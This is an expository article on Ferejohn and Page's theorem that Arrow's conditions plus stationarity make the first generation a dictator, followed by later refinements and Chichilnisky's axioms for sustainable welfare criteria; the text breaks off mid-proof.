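# Ferejohn and Page's theorem on intertemporal choice and the dictatorship of the first generation

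## Background: Arrow's conditions, endless generations and stationarity

Ferejohn and Page's theorem is a result in social choice theory, the part of economics that studies rules for combining many people's preferences into one group ranking. Here the group is an endless sequence of generations, and the choices, such as how fast to use up a natural resource, have effects that never end. The theorem shows that any rule satisfying a short list of conditions, most of them from the economist Kenneth Arrow, makes the first generation a dictator. This means that whenever the first generation strictly prefers one option to another, society prefers it too.

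In *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, John Ferejohn and Talbot Page (1978) criticized discounting, the practice of giving well-being less weight the later it arrives. They presented the paper in New York in late December 1977, at the winter meeting of the American Agricultural Economics Association, among papers on natural resource economics. Their abstract describes their purposes as modest: to set up a framework, to reinterpret some earlier results within it, and to show that discounting fails a test of fairness "in a surprisingly strong fashion". In the longer term, they hoped to clarify what fairness between generations can mean. Ideas of fairness often amount to demands for symmetry, and writing those demands as axioms makes it possible to check which rules satisfy them.

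### Streams, profiles and Arrow's conditions

Suppose a fishery can yield a small, medium or large catch in each period. A stream is an endless list of catches, one for each generation in order. The steady stream is (medium, medium, medium, …), and the boom is (large, small, small, …). Each generation ranks all the streams, with ties allowed. Because it ranks entire streams, generation seven may have views about what generation two should catch. A profile lists every generation's ranking. A social welfare function, in Arrow's sense, is a rule that turns each admissible profile into one social ranking of the streams.

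Bossert and Suzumura (2012), in *Multi-Profile Intertemporal Social Choice*, a survey of the work that followed the 1978 paper, state Arrow's conditions for this setting:

- Unlimited domain: every profile is admissible. The rule must produce a ranking even if generation seven prefers the boom, from which it gains nothing.
- Weak Pareto: if every generation strictly prefers one stream to another, so does society. If they all prefer steady to boom, steady ranks above boom.
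- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social order of two streams depends only on how each generation ranks those two. If generation three changes its mind about a stream of small catches forever, the order of steady and boom stays put.
- A complete and transitive social ranking: society can compare any two streams, and if it puts steady above boom and boom above small catches forever, it puts steady above small catches forever.

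A dictator is a voter whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever the other voters prefer. The term describes the aggregation rule, so the first generation can be a dictator without seizing power or even knowing that the rule exists.

Arrow proved his impossibility theorem in 1950. As Eastaugh (2023) states it in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, any rule for finitely many voters and three or more alternatives that satisfies the conditions above has a dictator.

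### Why infinitely many voters can escape

Julian Blau knew by 1960 that Arrow's theorem depends on the population being finite, but he never published the observation. Peter Fishburn published it in 1970. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained the reason for it in 1972, and so did Hansson (1976) in *The existence of group preference functions*, which had circulated since 1972. Ferejohn and Page took Hansson's paper as their starting point.

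The explanation uses the idea of a decisive coalition, one whose members' unanimous strict preference always becomes society's preference, whatever everyone else prefers. A dictator is a decisive coalition with one member. Hansson proved that under Arrow's conditions the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter. This means that the empty coalition is not decisive, that exactly one of any coalition and its complement (everyone else) is decisive, and that the overlap of any two decisive coalitions is also decisive.

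The overlap property comes from transitivity. Let S and T be decisive coalitions, and take three streams a, b and c. Suppose everyone in S prefers a to b, and everyone in T prefers c to a. Society then ranks a above b, because S is decisive, and c above a, because T is. By transitivity, it ranks c above b. Only the generations in both S and T had to prefer c to b; the rest could rank those two streams either way. By independence, society's ranking of c and b depends only on how the generations rank those two streams, so the preference of the generations in both coalitions is enough for society to rank c above b.

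The property about complements follows from completeness. If S is not decisive, then in some profile everyone in S prefers some stream a to some stream c, while society ranks c at least as high as a. If we move a third stream b below a in everyone's ranking, and below c in the rankings of everyone outside S, the social ranking of a and c stays the same by independence. Society ranks a above b by weak Pareto, so it also ranks c above b. Only the generations outside S had to prefer c to b for this to happen, so they are decisive.

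Both arguments follow the proof that Bossert and Suzumura (2008) wrote out in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*. Each establishes power over one pair of streams, and a lemma of Amartya Sen's extends that power to all pairs.

The overlap property is strong enough to rule out majority voting. Among three voters, any two form a majority, but the coalitions {1, 2} and {2, 3} overlap only in voter 2, who is not a majority. As a result, majority voting can produce cycles, in which society prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a.

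In a finite population, an ultrafilter of decisive coalitions must include a coalition with only one member. The whole population is decisive, by weak Pareto. For any member d of a decisive coalition with more than one member, either d alone is decisive or everybody except d is. In the second case, the coalition without d is also decisive, because it is the overlap of two decisive coalitions. Repeating this argument leaves a single decisive voter after finitely many steps. The ultrafilter then consists of all the coalitions that contain this voter, and is called a principal ultrafilter.

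With infinitely many generations, the search need never narrow to a single generation, because a decisive coalition may remain however many generations are removed one by one. An ultrafilter with no single decisive member is called a free ultrafilter. Each free ultrafilter defines a rule for ranking alternatives. Society prefers a to b if the generations that strictly prefer a to b form one of the ultrafilter's coalitions, prefers b to a if those that strictly prefer b to a form one, and otherwise ranks the two as equal. This ranking is complete, and the overlap property makes it transitive. The rule satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and has no dictator.

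This rule may not be fair. No finite group of generations is decisive under it, because the search just described would narrow such a group down to a dictator. So whatever all the generations after the millionth agree on becomes the social preference, even if the first million all disagree. But the rule does treat any two generations alike. If generations one and nine swapped their rankings, the social ranking would not change.

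A more practical problem is that nobody can write such a rule down. It would first have to specify whether the even-numbered or the odd-numbered generations are decisive. If the even ones are, the next choice is between the multiples of four and the remaining even numbers. This continues through every possible way of dividing the generations, and no formula gives answers that all fit together under the overlap property. Bossert and Suzumura note that the proof that free ultrafilters exist relies on some form of the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many selections at once without specifying how to make them. Eastaugh explains that the standard axioms of set theory do not suffice without it. Brunner and Mihara (2000), in *Arrow's Theorem, Weglorz' Models and the Axiom of Choice*, mention future generations as one interpretation of an infinite society. They work with models of set theory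 that lack the axiom. In some of these models, an infinite population can have no free ultrafilter, and Arrow's theorem then holds for it as it does for a finite one.

Allowing fewer coalitions and profiles reduces the need for the axiom of choice. Eastaugh proved that when both can be listed one by one, Fishburn's result requires no stronger assumptions than some standard theorems of analysis. This helps little here, because unlimited domain admits every profile, and there are too many to list. The social rankings that free ultrafilters generate also fail to be continuous on most standard definitions, so tiny changes in the streams can change the ranking abruptly. The escape is close to useless as a guide for a fisheries board, but it is still true that Arrow's conditions alone do not force a dictatorship when there are infinitely many generations.

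### Stationarity and the discounted sum

Nothing so far depends on the order of the generations. Arrow's voters could be labelled in any way, and the infinite population in Fishburn's theorem needs no order. According to Bossert and Suzumura, Ferejohn and Page added time that runs in one direction. They did this through stationarity, a condition they took from the economist Tjalling Koopmans.

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) studied a single ranking of consumption programmes over an infinite future to find out where impatience, the preference for having good things sooner, comes from. He showed that a few postulates about the ranking, including stationarity, logically imply impatience for at least some broad classes of programmes, so he did not have to assume it as a fact about human psychology.

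A ranking is stationary if, whenever two streams start with the same outcome, deleting that outcome and moving everything one period earlier leaves their order unchanged. Take these two:

(medium, large, small, small, small, …)
(medium, small, large, small, small, …)

Both give generation one a medium catch. Delete it, and the comparison becomes

(large, small, small, small, …)
(small, large, small, small, …)

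Stationarity requires the same answer to both comparisons. If the single large catch should go to generation two rather than generation three, it should also go to generation one rather than generation two. The condition has some appeal as a symmetry requirement, since it applies the same standard whether the choice begins today or one period later.

Discounting satisfies it. Let u(x₁) be the well-being that generation one gets from its outcome in stream x, u(x₂) the well-being of generation two, and so on. The discounted sum is

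W(x) = u(x₁) + βu(x₂) + β²u(x₃) + …

where the discount factor β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.9, a unit of well-being for generation fifty counts for about 0.6 percent of what it would count for generation one. Now let streams x and y share their first outcome. The first terms cancel, and

W(x) − W(y) = β[u(x₂) − u(y₂)] + β²[u(x₃) − u(y₃)] + …
= β[W(x₂, x₃, …) − W(y₂, y₃, …)].

Since β is positive, the difference has the same sign before and after the deletion, so the order of the two streams does not change.

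Deriving discounting from stationarity takes more assumptions than the reverse. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, found that Koopmans had never said exactly which programmes his ranking covered, and that his axioms limited how high or low utility could go, which he had not foreseen. In their corrected version, a ranking orders programmes by a discounted sum exactly when it is stationary and meets several further conditions, including a form of continuity, a requirement that the first period matter, and a requirement that the sufficiently remote future have little effect on any comparison.

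The dictatorship of the first generation depends on those further conditions, because stationarity alone does not favour the present. If two streams differ for only finitely many generations, one can compare them by adding up the differences in well-being without discounting, and that comparison is also stationary.

The discounted sum also differs from the rules Arrow studied. It is a welfare criterion, a single ranking of streams of well-being numbers. It takes each generation's utility as fixed, so there is no profile of rankings to vary. To use stationarity in Arrow's setting, Ferejohn and Page had to turn a property of one ranking into a condition on a rule that handles every profile. They required the social ranking to be stationary whatever the profile, and they held the profile fixed during the deletion. Generation one's catch disappears from both streams and the later catches move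 up a place, but generation one's preferences still count in the new comparison. Much depends on this condition, which Bossert and Suzumura find "rather demanding".

Arrow's conditions imply that any finite population has a dictator. An infinite population can avoid one, but only through a rule that nobody can state. This escape relies on a population in which no position is special, whereas a sequence of generations has a first member and no last, and stationarity only shifts outcomes toward earlier generations. In 1978, Ferejohn and Page asked whether a society of generations ordered in time could still avoid a dictator if stationarity were added to Arrow's conditions.

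## Checking the proof, and whether any rule meets its conditions

Ferejohn and Page proved that under any rule that satisfies both Arrow's conditions and stationarity, the first generation is a dictator. They acknowledged that they had not shown that such a rule exists.

### The proof

The 2012 survey by Bossert and Suzumura sets the proof out in full. It needs only two outcomes, a and b, and one profile, in which every generation cares only about its own outcome and prefers a to b. The generations have the same tastes and differ only over who gets what. The proof compares four streams:

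| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | a | b | a | b | a | b | … |
| Q | b | a | b | a | b | a | … |
| aP | a | a | b | a | b | a | … |
| bQ | b | b | a | b | a | b | … |

The stream aP is P with an extra a in front, and bQ is Q with an extra b in front. Deleting the first outcome turns aP into P, P into Q, Q into P, and bQ into Q.

The odd generations prefer P to Q, and the even generations prefer Q to P. Under Arrow's conditions, either a coalition or its complement is decisive, but never both, so exactly one of these two groups is decisive.

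Suppose the even generations are. Society then ranks Q above P, and stationarity extends this to two more pairs. P and aP both start with a, and deleting it leaves Q and P, so society must rank P above aP. Q and bQ both start with b, and deleting it leaves P and Q, so society must rank bQ above Q. Writing > for "ranks above", this gives

bQ > Q > P > aP

and, by transitivity, bQ > aP. But every even generation gets a in aP and b in bQ. If the even generations were decisive, society would have to rank aP above bQ. So they are not decisive, and the odd generations are.

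Society therefore ranks P above Q, and the same two deletions now reverse the whole chain:

aP > P > Q > bQ

Only generations 3, 5, 7 and so on prefer bQ to aP. Society prefers aP to bQ, so these generations are not a decisive coalition, and their complement {1, 2, 4, 6, …} is. The odd generations {1, 3, 5, …} are also decisive. These two decisive coalitions overlap only in generation one, which is therefore a dictator. Decisiveness is a property of the rule, so the conclusion holds for every profile, although the proof used only one.

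Most of the proof relies on Arrow's conditions. They imply the facts about complements and overlaps, unlimited domain ensures that the rule applies to this profile, and transitivity links the chains. But Arrow's conditions alone would allow either the odd or the even generations to be decisive, and stationarity is needed to determine which. The proof does not use continuity, although deriving the discounted sum from stationarity does require it. Bossert and Suzumura consider its absence an advantage because they regard continuity as a rather technical requirement.

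The fishery shows why a later generation cannot be the dictator. Suppose generation two dictates and cares only about its own catch. It prefers the first of these streams to the second:

(medium, large, small, small, small, …)
(medium, small, large, small, small, …)

Deleting the shared medium catch leaves

(large, small, small, small, …)
(small, large, small, small, …)

and now generation two gets the large catch in the second stream. Its preference flips, society's ranking flips with it, and stationarity fails. The same trick works against generation fifty, with a large catch that goes to generation fifty in one stream and to generation fifty-one in the other. It does not work against generation one, because stationarity applies only to streams with the same first outcome, and a selfish generation one is indifferent between those. Bossert and Suzumura trace the asymmetry to the direction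 of time. A society can leave its first period behind and reassess what remains, but it cannot leave a later period behind while an earlier one is still to come.

### No rule satisfies the conditions

If any rule satisfies the conditions, generation one dictates under it. The obvious candidate is the rule that simply copies generation one's ranking. It satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and its rankings are complete and transitive. But unlimited domain lets generation one have any ranking at all, including this one:

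(medium, large, large, large, …) > (medium, medium, medium, …) > (large, large, large, …)

Such a generation might want large catches for its descendants, but only after the fish stock has recovered for one period. Deleting the initial medium catch from the first two streams leaves large catches forever and medium catches forever. Generation one ranks these in the opposite order, so a society that follows it violates stationarity. The theorem requires a dictator, and no other generation can be one, so no rule satisfies all the conditions.

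Bossert and Suzumura used constant streams like these in a June 2008 draft that presented the impossibility as a new result. Two months later, after Susumu Cato had pointed them to an earlier paper, they credited Edward Packel in their next version. Packel had proved a stronger result in 1980, that no rule that produces complete rankings can satisfy unlimited domain, weak Pareto and stationarity. His result does not require independence or transitivity. Bossert and Suzumura then showed that completeness is unnecessary as well.

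One profile is enough to produce the contradiction. In it, every odd generation prefers b to a, and every even generation prefers a to b. Each generation cares only about its own outcomes, except generation one, which compares two streams by period one first and then by period three if they tie.

In the table above, Q now gives every generation the outcome it likes, and P gives every generation the outcome it dislikes, so by weak Pareto society ranks Q above P. Adding a to the front of P moves all of P's outcomes one period later. In the resulting stream, aP, every generation from the second onward gets the outcome it likes and therefore prefers aP to P. Generation one gets a in both streams, so it compares period three, where aP has b and P has a, and also prefers aP. By weak Pareto, society ranks aP above P. Both streams begin with a, and deleting it turns aP into P and P into Q. Stationarity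 therefore requires society to rank P above Q, which contradicts the ranking weak Pareto gave for those two streams.

Generation one's interest in period three matters because weak Pareto applies only when every generation strictly prefers the same option. If generation one cared only about its own catch, it would be indifferent between aP and P, so weak Pareto would not rank them.

In their June 2008 draft, Bossert and Suzumura saw no clear reason why a generation's ranking should depend on what happened to its distant ancestors, so they considered profiles in which each generation's ranking depends only on its own period and later ones. The profile just described meets this restriction, and any set of admissible profiles that includes it leads to the same contradiction.

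So no rule satisfies Ferejohn and Page's conditions on the full domain, and their theorem is only vacuously true there. Any rule satisfying the conditions makes generation one a dictator, but it is equally true that any such rule makes generation seven a dictator. The theorem can apply to a real rule only if the argument works on a smaller set of profiles or with a different version of stationarity.

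### Packel's repair: stationary preferences

Packel kept the stationarity condition and restricted the profiles. If generation one's ranking must be stationary, society can copy it without contradiction, so a rule that makes generation one the dictator exists.

If generation one is the dictator and its ranking is stationary and contains any strict preference, it must care about what happens after its own time. If it cared only about its own outcome, it would be indifferent between any two streams that begin with the same outcome. Stationarity would then require it to be indifferent between the streams that remain when that first outcome is removed. Since those could be any two streams, it would be indifferent between all streams. Generation one might instead rank streams by a discounted sum of every generation's well-being.

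The 2012 survey by Bossert and Suzumura also attributes to Packel the claim that when every generation's ranking must be stationary, the only rule left is dictatorship by generation one. As worded, this is wrong. Society could copy generation two's ranking, which is stationary by assumption, and still satisfy weak Pareto and independence. A rule based on a free ultrafilter also meets these conditions, and it has no dictator. Its social ranking is stationary because removing a shared first outcome from two streams doesn't change how any generation ranks them, so the same coalitions support each side.

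Generation one's special position returns if only its ranking has to be stationary and the others can rank streams however they like. A dictatorship of generation two then fails, because generation two's ranking might not be stationary, and society's ranking would then not be stationary either. Free ultrafilters fail for a similar reason, because they make the generations after the first jointly decisive, and those generations might all share a ranking that is not stationary. So the bias toward generation one depends on later generations being free to have preferences that are not stationary. Selfish preferences are one such kind, as the example of generation two's catch showed.

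### Selfish generations and the 1978 condition

Bossert and Suzumura thought it more natural to restrict the profiles differently, by admitting only selfish preferences. Each generation then ranks streams only by its own outcome.

On this domain, one rule satisfies weak Pareto and the 1978 stationarity condition. It applies generation one's tastes to every period. Society ranks two streams by generation one's taste in the first period where generation one would not be indifferent between their outcomes. If generation one likes large catches, society favours a large catch for generation nine, whatever generation nine would like.

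This rule violates independence, although Bossert and Suzumura wrote in August 2008 that it satisfies that condition too. Suppose two streams give generation one the same catch and differ only in generation two's catch, which is medium in one and large in the other. Generation one is indifferent between the streams because it cares only about its own catch. If it changes its mind about whether large catches are better than medium ones, it remains indifferent and no other generation's ranking of the two streams changes, but the social ranking reverses.

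The 2012 survey proves that no rule on the selfish domain can satisfy weak Pareto, independence and the 1978 condition together. The proof uses a third outcome, c, and compares P with C = (c, a, c, a, …). It also uses cP and cC, the streams formed by putting c in front of P and C. In one profile, every generation likes b best, then a, then c. Everyone prefers P to C, so society does too, and stationarity then requires it to rank cP above cC. In another profile, the odd generations like b best, then c, then a, and the even generations like a best, then b, then c. Everyone now prefers C to P, so society must rank cC above cP. But in both profiles, generation one is indifferent between cP and cC, and every other generation prefers cP. Independence therefore requires society to rank cP and cC the same way in both profiles, which contradicts the opposite rankings just derived.

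Replacing independence with Pareto indifference does not help either. Under this condition, society is indifferent between two streams if every generation is. Suppose the odd generations prefer c to a and are indifferent between a and b, while the even generations are indifferent between c and a and prefer both to b. Then everyone is indifferent between (c, c, a, c, a, …) and (c, a, b, a, b, …). If we delete the first c from each, everyone strictly prefers the first of the shortened streams.

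In all these examples, deleting an outcome moves each later outcome to an earlier generation with different tastes. Bossert and Suzumura call it "rather counter-intuitive" that generation one's preferences remain after the deletion and apply to an outcome that used to belong to generation two. The 1978 condition also requires the same set of possible outcomes in every period, since otherwise an outcome could not move to an earlier generation. Bossert and Suzumura noted in their June 2008 draft that this is restrictive, because technological progress is likely to change what people can consume several decades from now.

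### The chronological dictatorship

Their replacement is multi-profile stationarity. If two streams start with the same outcome, we delete that outcome and generation one's ranking. The rule must then rank the shortened streams under the shortened profile as it ranked the original streams under the original profile. In the fishery, the large catch still belongs to generation two, which is now the first generation.

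On the selfish domain, this removes the contradiction, but the first generation is still a dictator. Bossert and Suzumura proved that exactly one rule satisfies weak Pareto, independence, Pareto indifference and multi-profile stationarity. They call it the chronological dictatorship. Generation one decides unless it is indifferent, in which case generation two decides, and so on.

To show that generation one dictates, they return to the profile in which everyone prefers a to b. Suppose that the generations after the first were jointly decisive, and consider two cases:

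- The even generations are decisive. They prefer aP to P, so society ranks aP above P. After the deletion, it must rank P above Q. But the even generations prefer Q to P.
- The odd generations are decisive. Then so is their overlap with the generations after the first, which consists of generations 3, 5, 7 and so on. These prefer P to aP, so after the deletion society must rank Q above P. But they prefer P to Q.

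Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the generations after the first are not jointly decisive, and generation one is decisive. Since all the generations have the same tastes, removing generation one leaves the profile unchanged, so the argument does not depend on whether generation one's preferences are kept after the deletion. Bossert and Suzumura's objection explains why the 1978 condition leads to contradictions on the selfish domain, but correcting the condition does not make the rule fairer to later generations.

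The rest of the proof shows that if the earliest generations are indifferent between two streams, the first generation with a strict preference decides. Suppose generations one to four are indifferent between streams x and y, and generation five strictly prefers x. We can replace the first four outcomes of y with those of x. Every generation is indifferent to this change, so by Pareto indifference society is too. The two streams now share their first four outcomes, and we can delete these one at a time, along with the first four generations. Generation five is then first, so society must share its strict preference for x.

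If every generation prefers bigger catches, the chronological dictatorship ranks the first of these streams above the second:

(medium, large, small, small, small, …)
(medium, medium, large, large, large, …)

Generation one is indifferent, and generation two prefers large to medium. All later generations would strongly prefer the second stream, but their preferences do not affect the ranking.

In *Quasi-stationary social welfare functions*, Susumu Cato (2020) examined how far one can weaken multi-profile stationarity and still get a dictator. He kept selfish preferences and assumed at least four possible outcomes per period, so that for any three streams there is a fourth that differs from all of them in every period. This lets him show that the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter without assuming Pareto indifference.

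If the condition applies only to streams that share their first two outcomes, but the deletion still removes just one, then either generation one or generation two is a dictator. If the streams must share their first hundred outcomes, the dictator is one of the first hundred generations. A much weaker version, which applies only to streams that share their first outcome and differ for finitely many generations, allows rules with no dictator. Rules based on free ultrafilters satisfy this version, but only because they rank all such streams as equal, both before and after the deletion. Such a rule would rank large and small catches for the first million generations as equal, provided that later catches stayed the same.

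Packel had also found a way out that abandons Arrow's conditions altogether. As Cato describes it, the approach makes utilities comparable between generations, so a rule can use amounts of well-being as well as rankings. The discounted sum relies on such comparisons because it adds one generation's well-being to another's.

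## Testing a welfare criterion with Chichilnisky's axioms

In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, Graciela Chichilnisky (1996) also made well-being comparable between generations, so she had no conflicting rankings to combine. In her setting, each generation has a level of well-being between 0 and 1, and a welfare criterion gives every stream of these levels a score. She requires the criterion to be complete and sensitive. Sensitivity, which economists also call strong Pareto, means that making one generation better off and none worse off always raises the score.

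### Two kinds of dictatorship

Chichilnisky adds two axioms:

- No dictatorship of the present. Under a dictatorship of the present, some finite opening stretch settles every strict ranking. Changing what happens after that stretch, in either stream and in any way, never alters the ranking.
- No dictatorship of the future. Under a dictatorship of the future, the opening generations never matter. A strict ranking survives any change to the well-being of finitely many of them.

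A dictatorship of the present is much weaker than Ferejohn and Page's dictatorship of the first generation. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted sum ranks (0, 1, 1, 1, …) above (1, 0, 0, 0, …) by 9 to 1, although generation one would prefer the second stream. The discounted sum is still a dictatorship of the present. Because well-being never exceeds 1, all the generations after the Nth together add at most βᴺ/(1 − β) to the score, which shrinks toward zero as N grows. So if one stream scores higher than another, there is some N after which changes to later generations' well-being cannot reverse the ranking.

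Suppose stream A gives 1 to the first generation and 0 to everyone else, while stream B gives 0 to the first T generations and 1 to everyone after them. With a discount factor β of 0.9, A's discounted sum is 1 and B's is 10 × 0.9ᵀ. When T is 21, B's sum is 1.09, so B ranks higher. When T is 22, B's sum falls to 0.98 and A ranks higher, so the well-being of one generation outweighs that of infinitely many later ones. A higher discount factor only raises the T at which this happens. At 0.9999, it is about 92,000.

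Other familiar criteria also fail at least one of Chichilnisky's requirements:

| Criterion | How it ranks streams | What it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | By total well-being, with later generations counting less | No dictatorship of the present |
| Lim inf | By the lowest level to which well-being keeps returning | No dictatorship of the future |
| Long-run average | By average well-being over ever longer periods | No dictatorship of the future; completeness |
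| Overtaking | By which running total stays ahead in the end | Completeness |
| Ramsey's criterion | By the total shortfall from a level of 1 | Completeness |
| Rawlsian rule | By the level of the worst-off generation | Sensitivity |
| Basic needs | By how soon society meets basic needs for good | Sensitivity |

Chichilnisky's first theorem shows that some criteria meet all the requirements. We can build one by adding a dictatorship of the present to a dictatorship of the future. For streams whose well-being settles toward a limit, a simple version is

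C(x) = (1 − γ)(1 − β)(x₁ + βx₂ + β²x₃ + …) + γ lim xₜ

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the long run. The factor (1 − β) normalizes the discounted sum, so that a constant stream of 0.2 scores 0.2.

If β is 0.9 and γ is 0.1, A scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. B scores 0.9 × 0.9ᵀ + 0.1, which is more than 0.1 however large T is, so B ranks higher even if the good times begin only after a million generations. The opening generations alone don't determine this ranking, however many we include, because giving 1 to A's distant generations and 0 to B's would reverse it. They still count, since A ranks above a stream of zeros.

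Her second theorem describes every criterion that meets the requirements and is also continuous and independent. Continuity here means that small changes in well-being, even if they affect every generation, change the score only slightly. Independence means that the rate at which the criterion trades one generation's well-being for another's does not depend on how well off they are. Every such criterion has two parts: a weighted sum of the generations' well-being, with positive weights that have a finite total, and a long-run term that is unaffected by changes to any finite number of generations.

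Some streams, such as (1, 0, 1, 0, …), have no limit. Chichilnisky's *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997) extends the long-run term to them with the Hahn–Banach theorem, which, like the free ultrafilters, relies on a form of the axiom of choice. Using the lim inf as the long-run term avoids the axiom, but the criterion is then no longer independent.

### Who the long-run term protects

The long-run term gives no weight to generations that are distant but not infinitely so. If B is changed so that generations 23 to one million get 1 and everyone else gets 0, its limit becomes 0 and its score is just under 0.089. A scores 0.09 and ranks higher, although B is better for almost a million generations and A for only one. Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, call this a potentially serious concern, since almost every generation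 will live in the far but finite future.

The long-run term can also leave out an infinite group of generations. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky (1999), in *Intergenerational Choice*, describe a criterion that satisfies both axioms even though its long-run term depends only on even-numbered generations. They suggest reading the odd and even numbers as different possible futures, with odd-numbered generations living after a meteorite strike and even-numbered generations escaping it.

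They proved that no criterion of this kind can give long-run weight to every infinite group of generations. Label the generations with the fractions between 0 and 1, and for each real number in that range, choose an infinite sequence of fractions that approaches it. This gives uncountably many infinite groups, any two of which share only finitely many members. The long-run term ignores finite overlaps, so the groups count as separate. But because the total weight is finite, at most ten separate groups can each get more than a tenth of it, at most a hundred can each get more than a hundredth, and so on, so only countably many groups can get any weight. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky's remedy is to protect fewer groups, such as the generations that live with the consequences of a particular event.

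### The price is stationarity

Chichilnisky's criterion is not stationary. Set β to 0.5 and give the two parts equal weight:

| Stream | Normalized discounted sum | Limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, …) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, …) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0, …) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| (0, 0.2, 0.2, …) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The stream with a single good period ranks higher at first, but ranks lower once we put a 0 in front of both streams. This is because the delay halves the difference between their discounted sums but doesn't change the difference between their limits.

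This makes it hard for a society to keep to its plans. If generation one gets 0 either way, it prefers that all later generations get 0.2. When generation two later applies the same criterion to what remains, it prefers to take 1 for itself and leave nothing.

Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020), in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, explain that a society whose criterion isn't stationary must give up time invariance or time consistency, because any two of the three properties imply the third. Time invariance means that every generation uses the same criterion for the periods still to come. Time consistency means that later generations agree with the earlier ranking of what remains.

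If the criterion is not time invariant, generation two would have to put a weight of one third on the discounted sum to agree with generation one in the example, and generation three a weight of one fifth. By generation ten the weight would be below 0.2 percent, and the criterion would be close to a dictatorship of the future.

Asheim and Ekeland keep time invariance and study what generations would do if they all used Chichilnisky's criterion. They use Frank Ramsey's growth model, in which a stock, such as capital or fish, produces output that society can consume or add to the stock. The larger the stock, the less an extra unit yields. If society maximizes the discounted sum of well-being, it builds up or runs down the stock until the yield on an extra unit equals the discount rate, the rate at which the weight on well-being falls over time.

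Under Chichilnisky's criterion, this model has no best path. Society can improve any plan that reaches a good long-run level by following the discounted path a little longer before turning toward that level. This raises the discounted part of the score and leaves the limit unchanged. But if society delays the turn forever, it loses the long-run benefit. In a model of a renewable resource, Chichilnisky finds that a best path exists only if the discount rate falls toward zero over time.

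Asheim and Ekeland therefore treat the generations as players in a game. Each controls consumption only briefly and takes as given how later generations will respond to the stock it leaves them. If later generations will move to the same long-run stock whatever happens, no generation can affect the limit, so each maximizes the discounted part of the criterion and society follows the discounted path. But if later generations will preserve the stock at some level and run it down once it falls below that level, a generation that overfishes would reduce catches forever, and the long-run term gives it a reason not to overfish.

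For example, if the discount rate is 4 percent, a society that maximizes the discounted sum runs down a large fish stock until an extra unit yields 4 percent. Now suppose the long run also has a weight of one half. Asheim and Ekeland assume that each generation coordinates on nearly the best equilibrium available and expects later generations to do the same. Society then preserves any stock at which an extra unit yields between 2 and 4 percent, and runs down a larger stock only until that yield reaches 2 percent. If the stock starts so small that an extra unit yields more than 4 percent, society follows the discounted path in every equilibrium, whatever the weight on the long run.

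Asheim and Ekeland consider these outcomes attractive because the present generation helps later ones that would otherwise be worse off, but does not have an unlimited duty to save for those that will be better off. However, the discounted path remains an equilibrium even when the stock is large, so whether the criterion protects later generations depends on how they coordinate.

### Why stationarity favours the present

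Asheim and colleagues proved that the conflict also arises for criteria that don't follow Chichilnisky's formula. Any continuous, sensitive and stationary criterion is a dictatorship of the present on all streams that converge to a limit.

The argument is simplest for constant streams. By continuity, every stream has a constant level that would be equally good, so we can measure the stream by that level. If we put 0.2 in front of an endless run of 1s, the equivalent level falls below 1, because generation one is now worse off. If we put another 0.2 in front, stationarity lets us replace everything after it with its equivalent constant level, so the new 0.2 lowers the level again. The level keeps falling with each added 0.2 and, by continuity, converges to 0.2. Similarly, repeatedly putting 0.3 in front of an endless run of zeros raises the equivalent level toward 0.3.

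A long enough run of 0.3s followed by 0 forever therefore ranks above an equally long run of 0.2s followed by 1 forever. For the discounted sum with β = 0.9, the runs must be at least 23 terms long.

Asheim and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier discussion of the conflict between stationarity and avoiding a dictatorship of the present. They do not cite Ferejohn and Page. They may be right about Chichilnisky's notion of dictatorship, but Ferejohn and Page had connected stationarity with a dictatorship four decades earlier.

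Neither theorem is a special case of the other. The later one requires continuity and has a weaker conclusion, but some criteria, including the discounted sum, satisfy its assumptions. On the full domain, no criterion satisfies the assumptions of Ferejohn and Page's theorem.

Even without continuity, stationarity and strong Pareto favour earlier generations to some extent. Asheim and colleagues credit Bhaskar Dutta with a result about the streams P and Q from Ferejohn and Page's proof, with 1 for a and 0 for b:

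P = (1, 0, 1, 0, …)
Q = (0, 1, 0, 1, …)

Suppose a transitive ranking puts Q at least as high as P. Putting a 1 in front of both turns Q into P, and P into (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). By stationarity, P must rank at least as high as this last stream, and by transitivity so must Q. But the last stream gives the first generation more than Q does and everyone else the same, so strong Pareto ranks it above Q. This is a contradiction, so if the ranking compares P and Q, it ranks P above Q.

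Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, note that some economists have proposed equal-treatment axioms under which P and Q are equally good. Anyone who accepts such an axiom has to reject strong Pareto or stationarity. But one can prefer P without discounting. The overtaking criterion also ranks P first, because P's running total of well-being is never lower than Q's and is higher after every odd-numbered generation.

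A weaker form of equal treatment requires only that the score stay the same when finitely many generations swap levels of well-being. Kaushik Basu and Mitra had shown that no criterion, stationary or not, can satisfy both this condition and strong Pareto while giving every stream a numerical score. Asheim and colleagues therefore weakened strong Pareto to restricted dominance, which requires that a stream in which everyone has the same well-being become worse if generation one is made worse off. They also assumed that making people better off never lowers the score, and that the score of a constant stream does not jump as its level changes within some range.

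These conditions still conflict with stationarity. Take two levels in that range, with a below b. The stream (a, b, b, b, …) scores at least as much as constant a and less than constant b, so it is exactly as good as some constant level c below b. Writing ~ for "is as good as", we get:

- (a, b, b, b, …) ~ (c, c, c, …), by the choice of c.
- (c, a, b, b, …) ~ (c, c, c, …), by stationarity, with c added in front.
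- (a, c, b, b, …) ~ (c, c, c, …), by swapping the first two generations.
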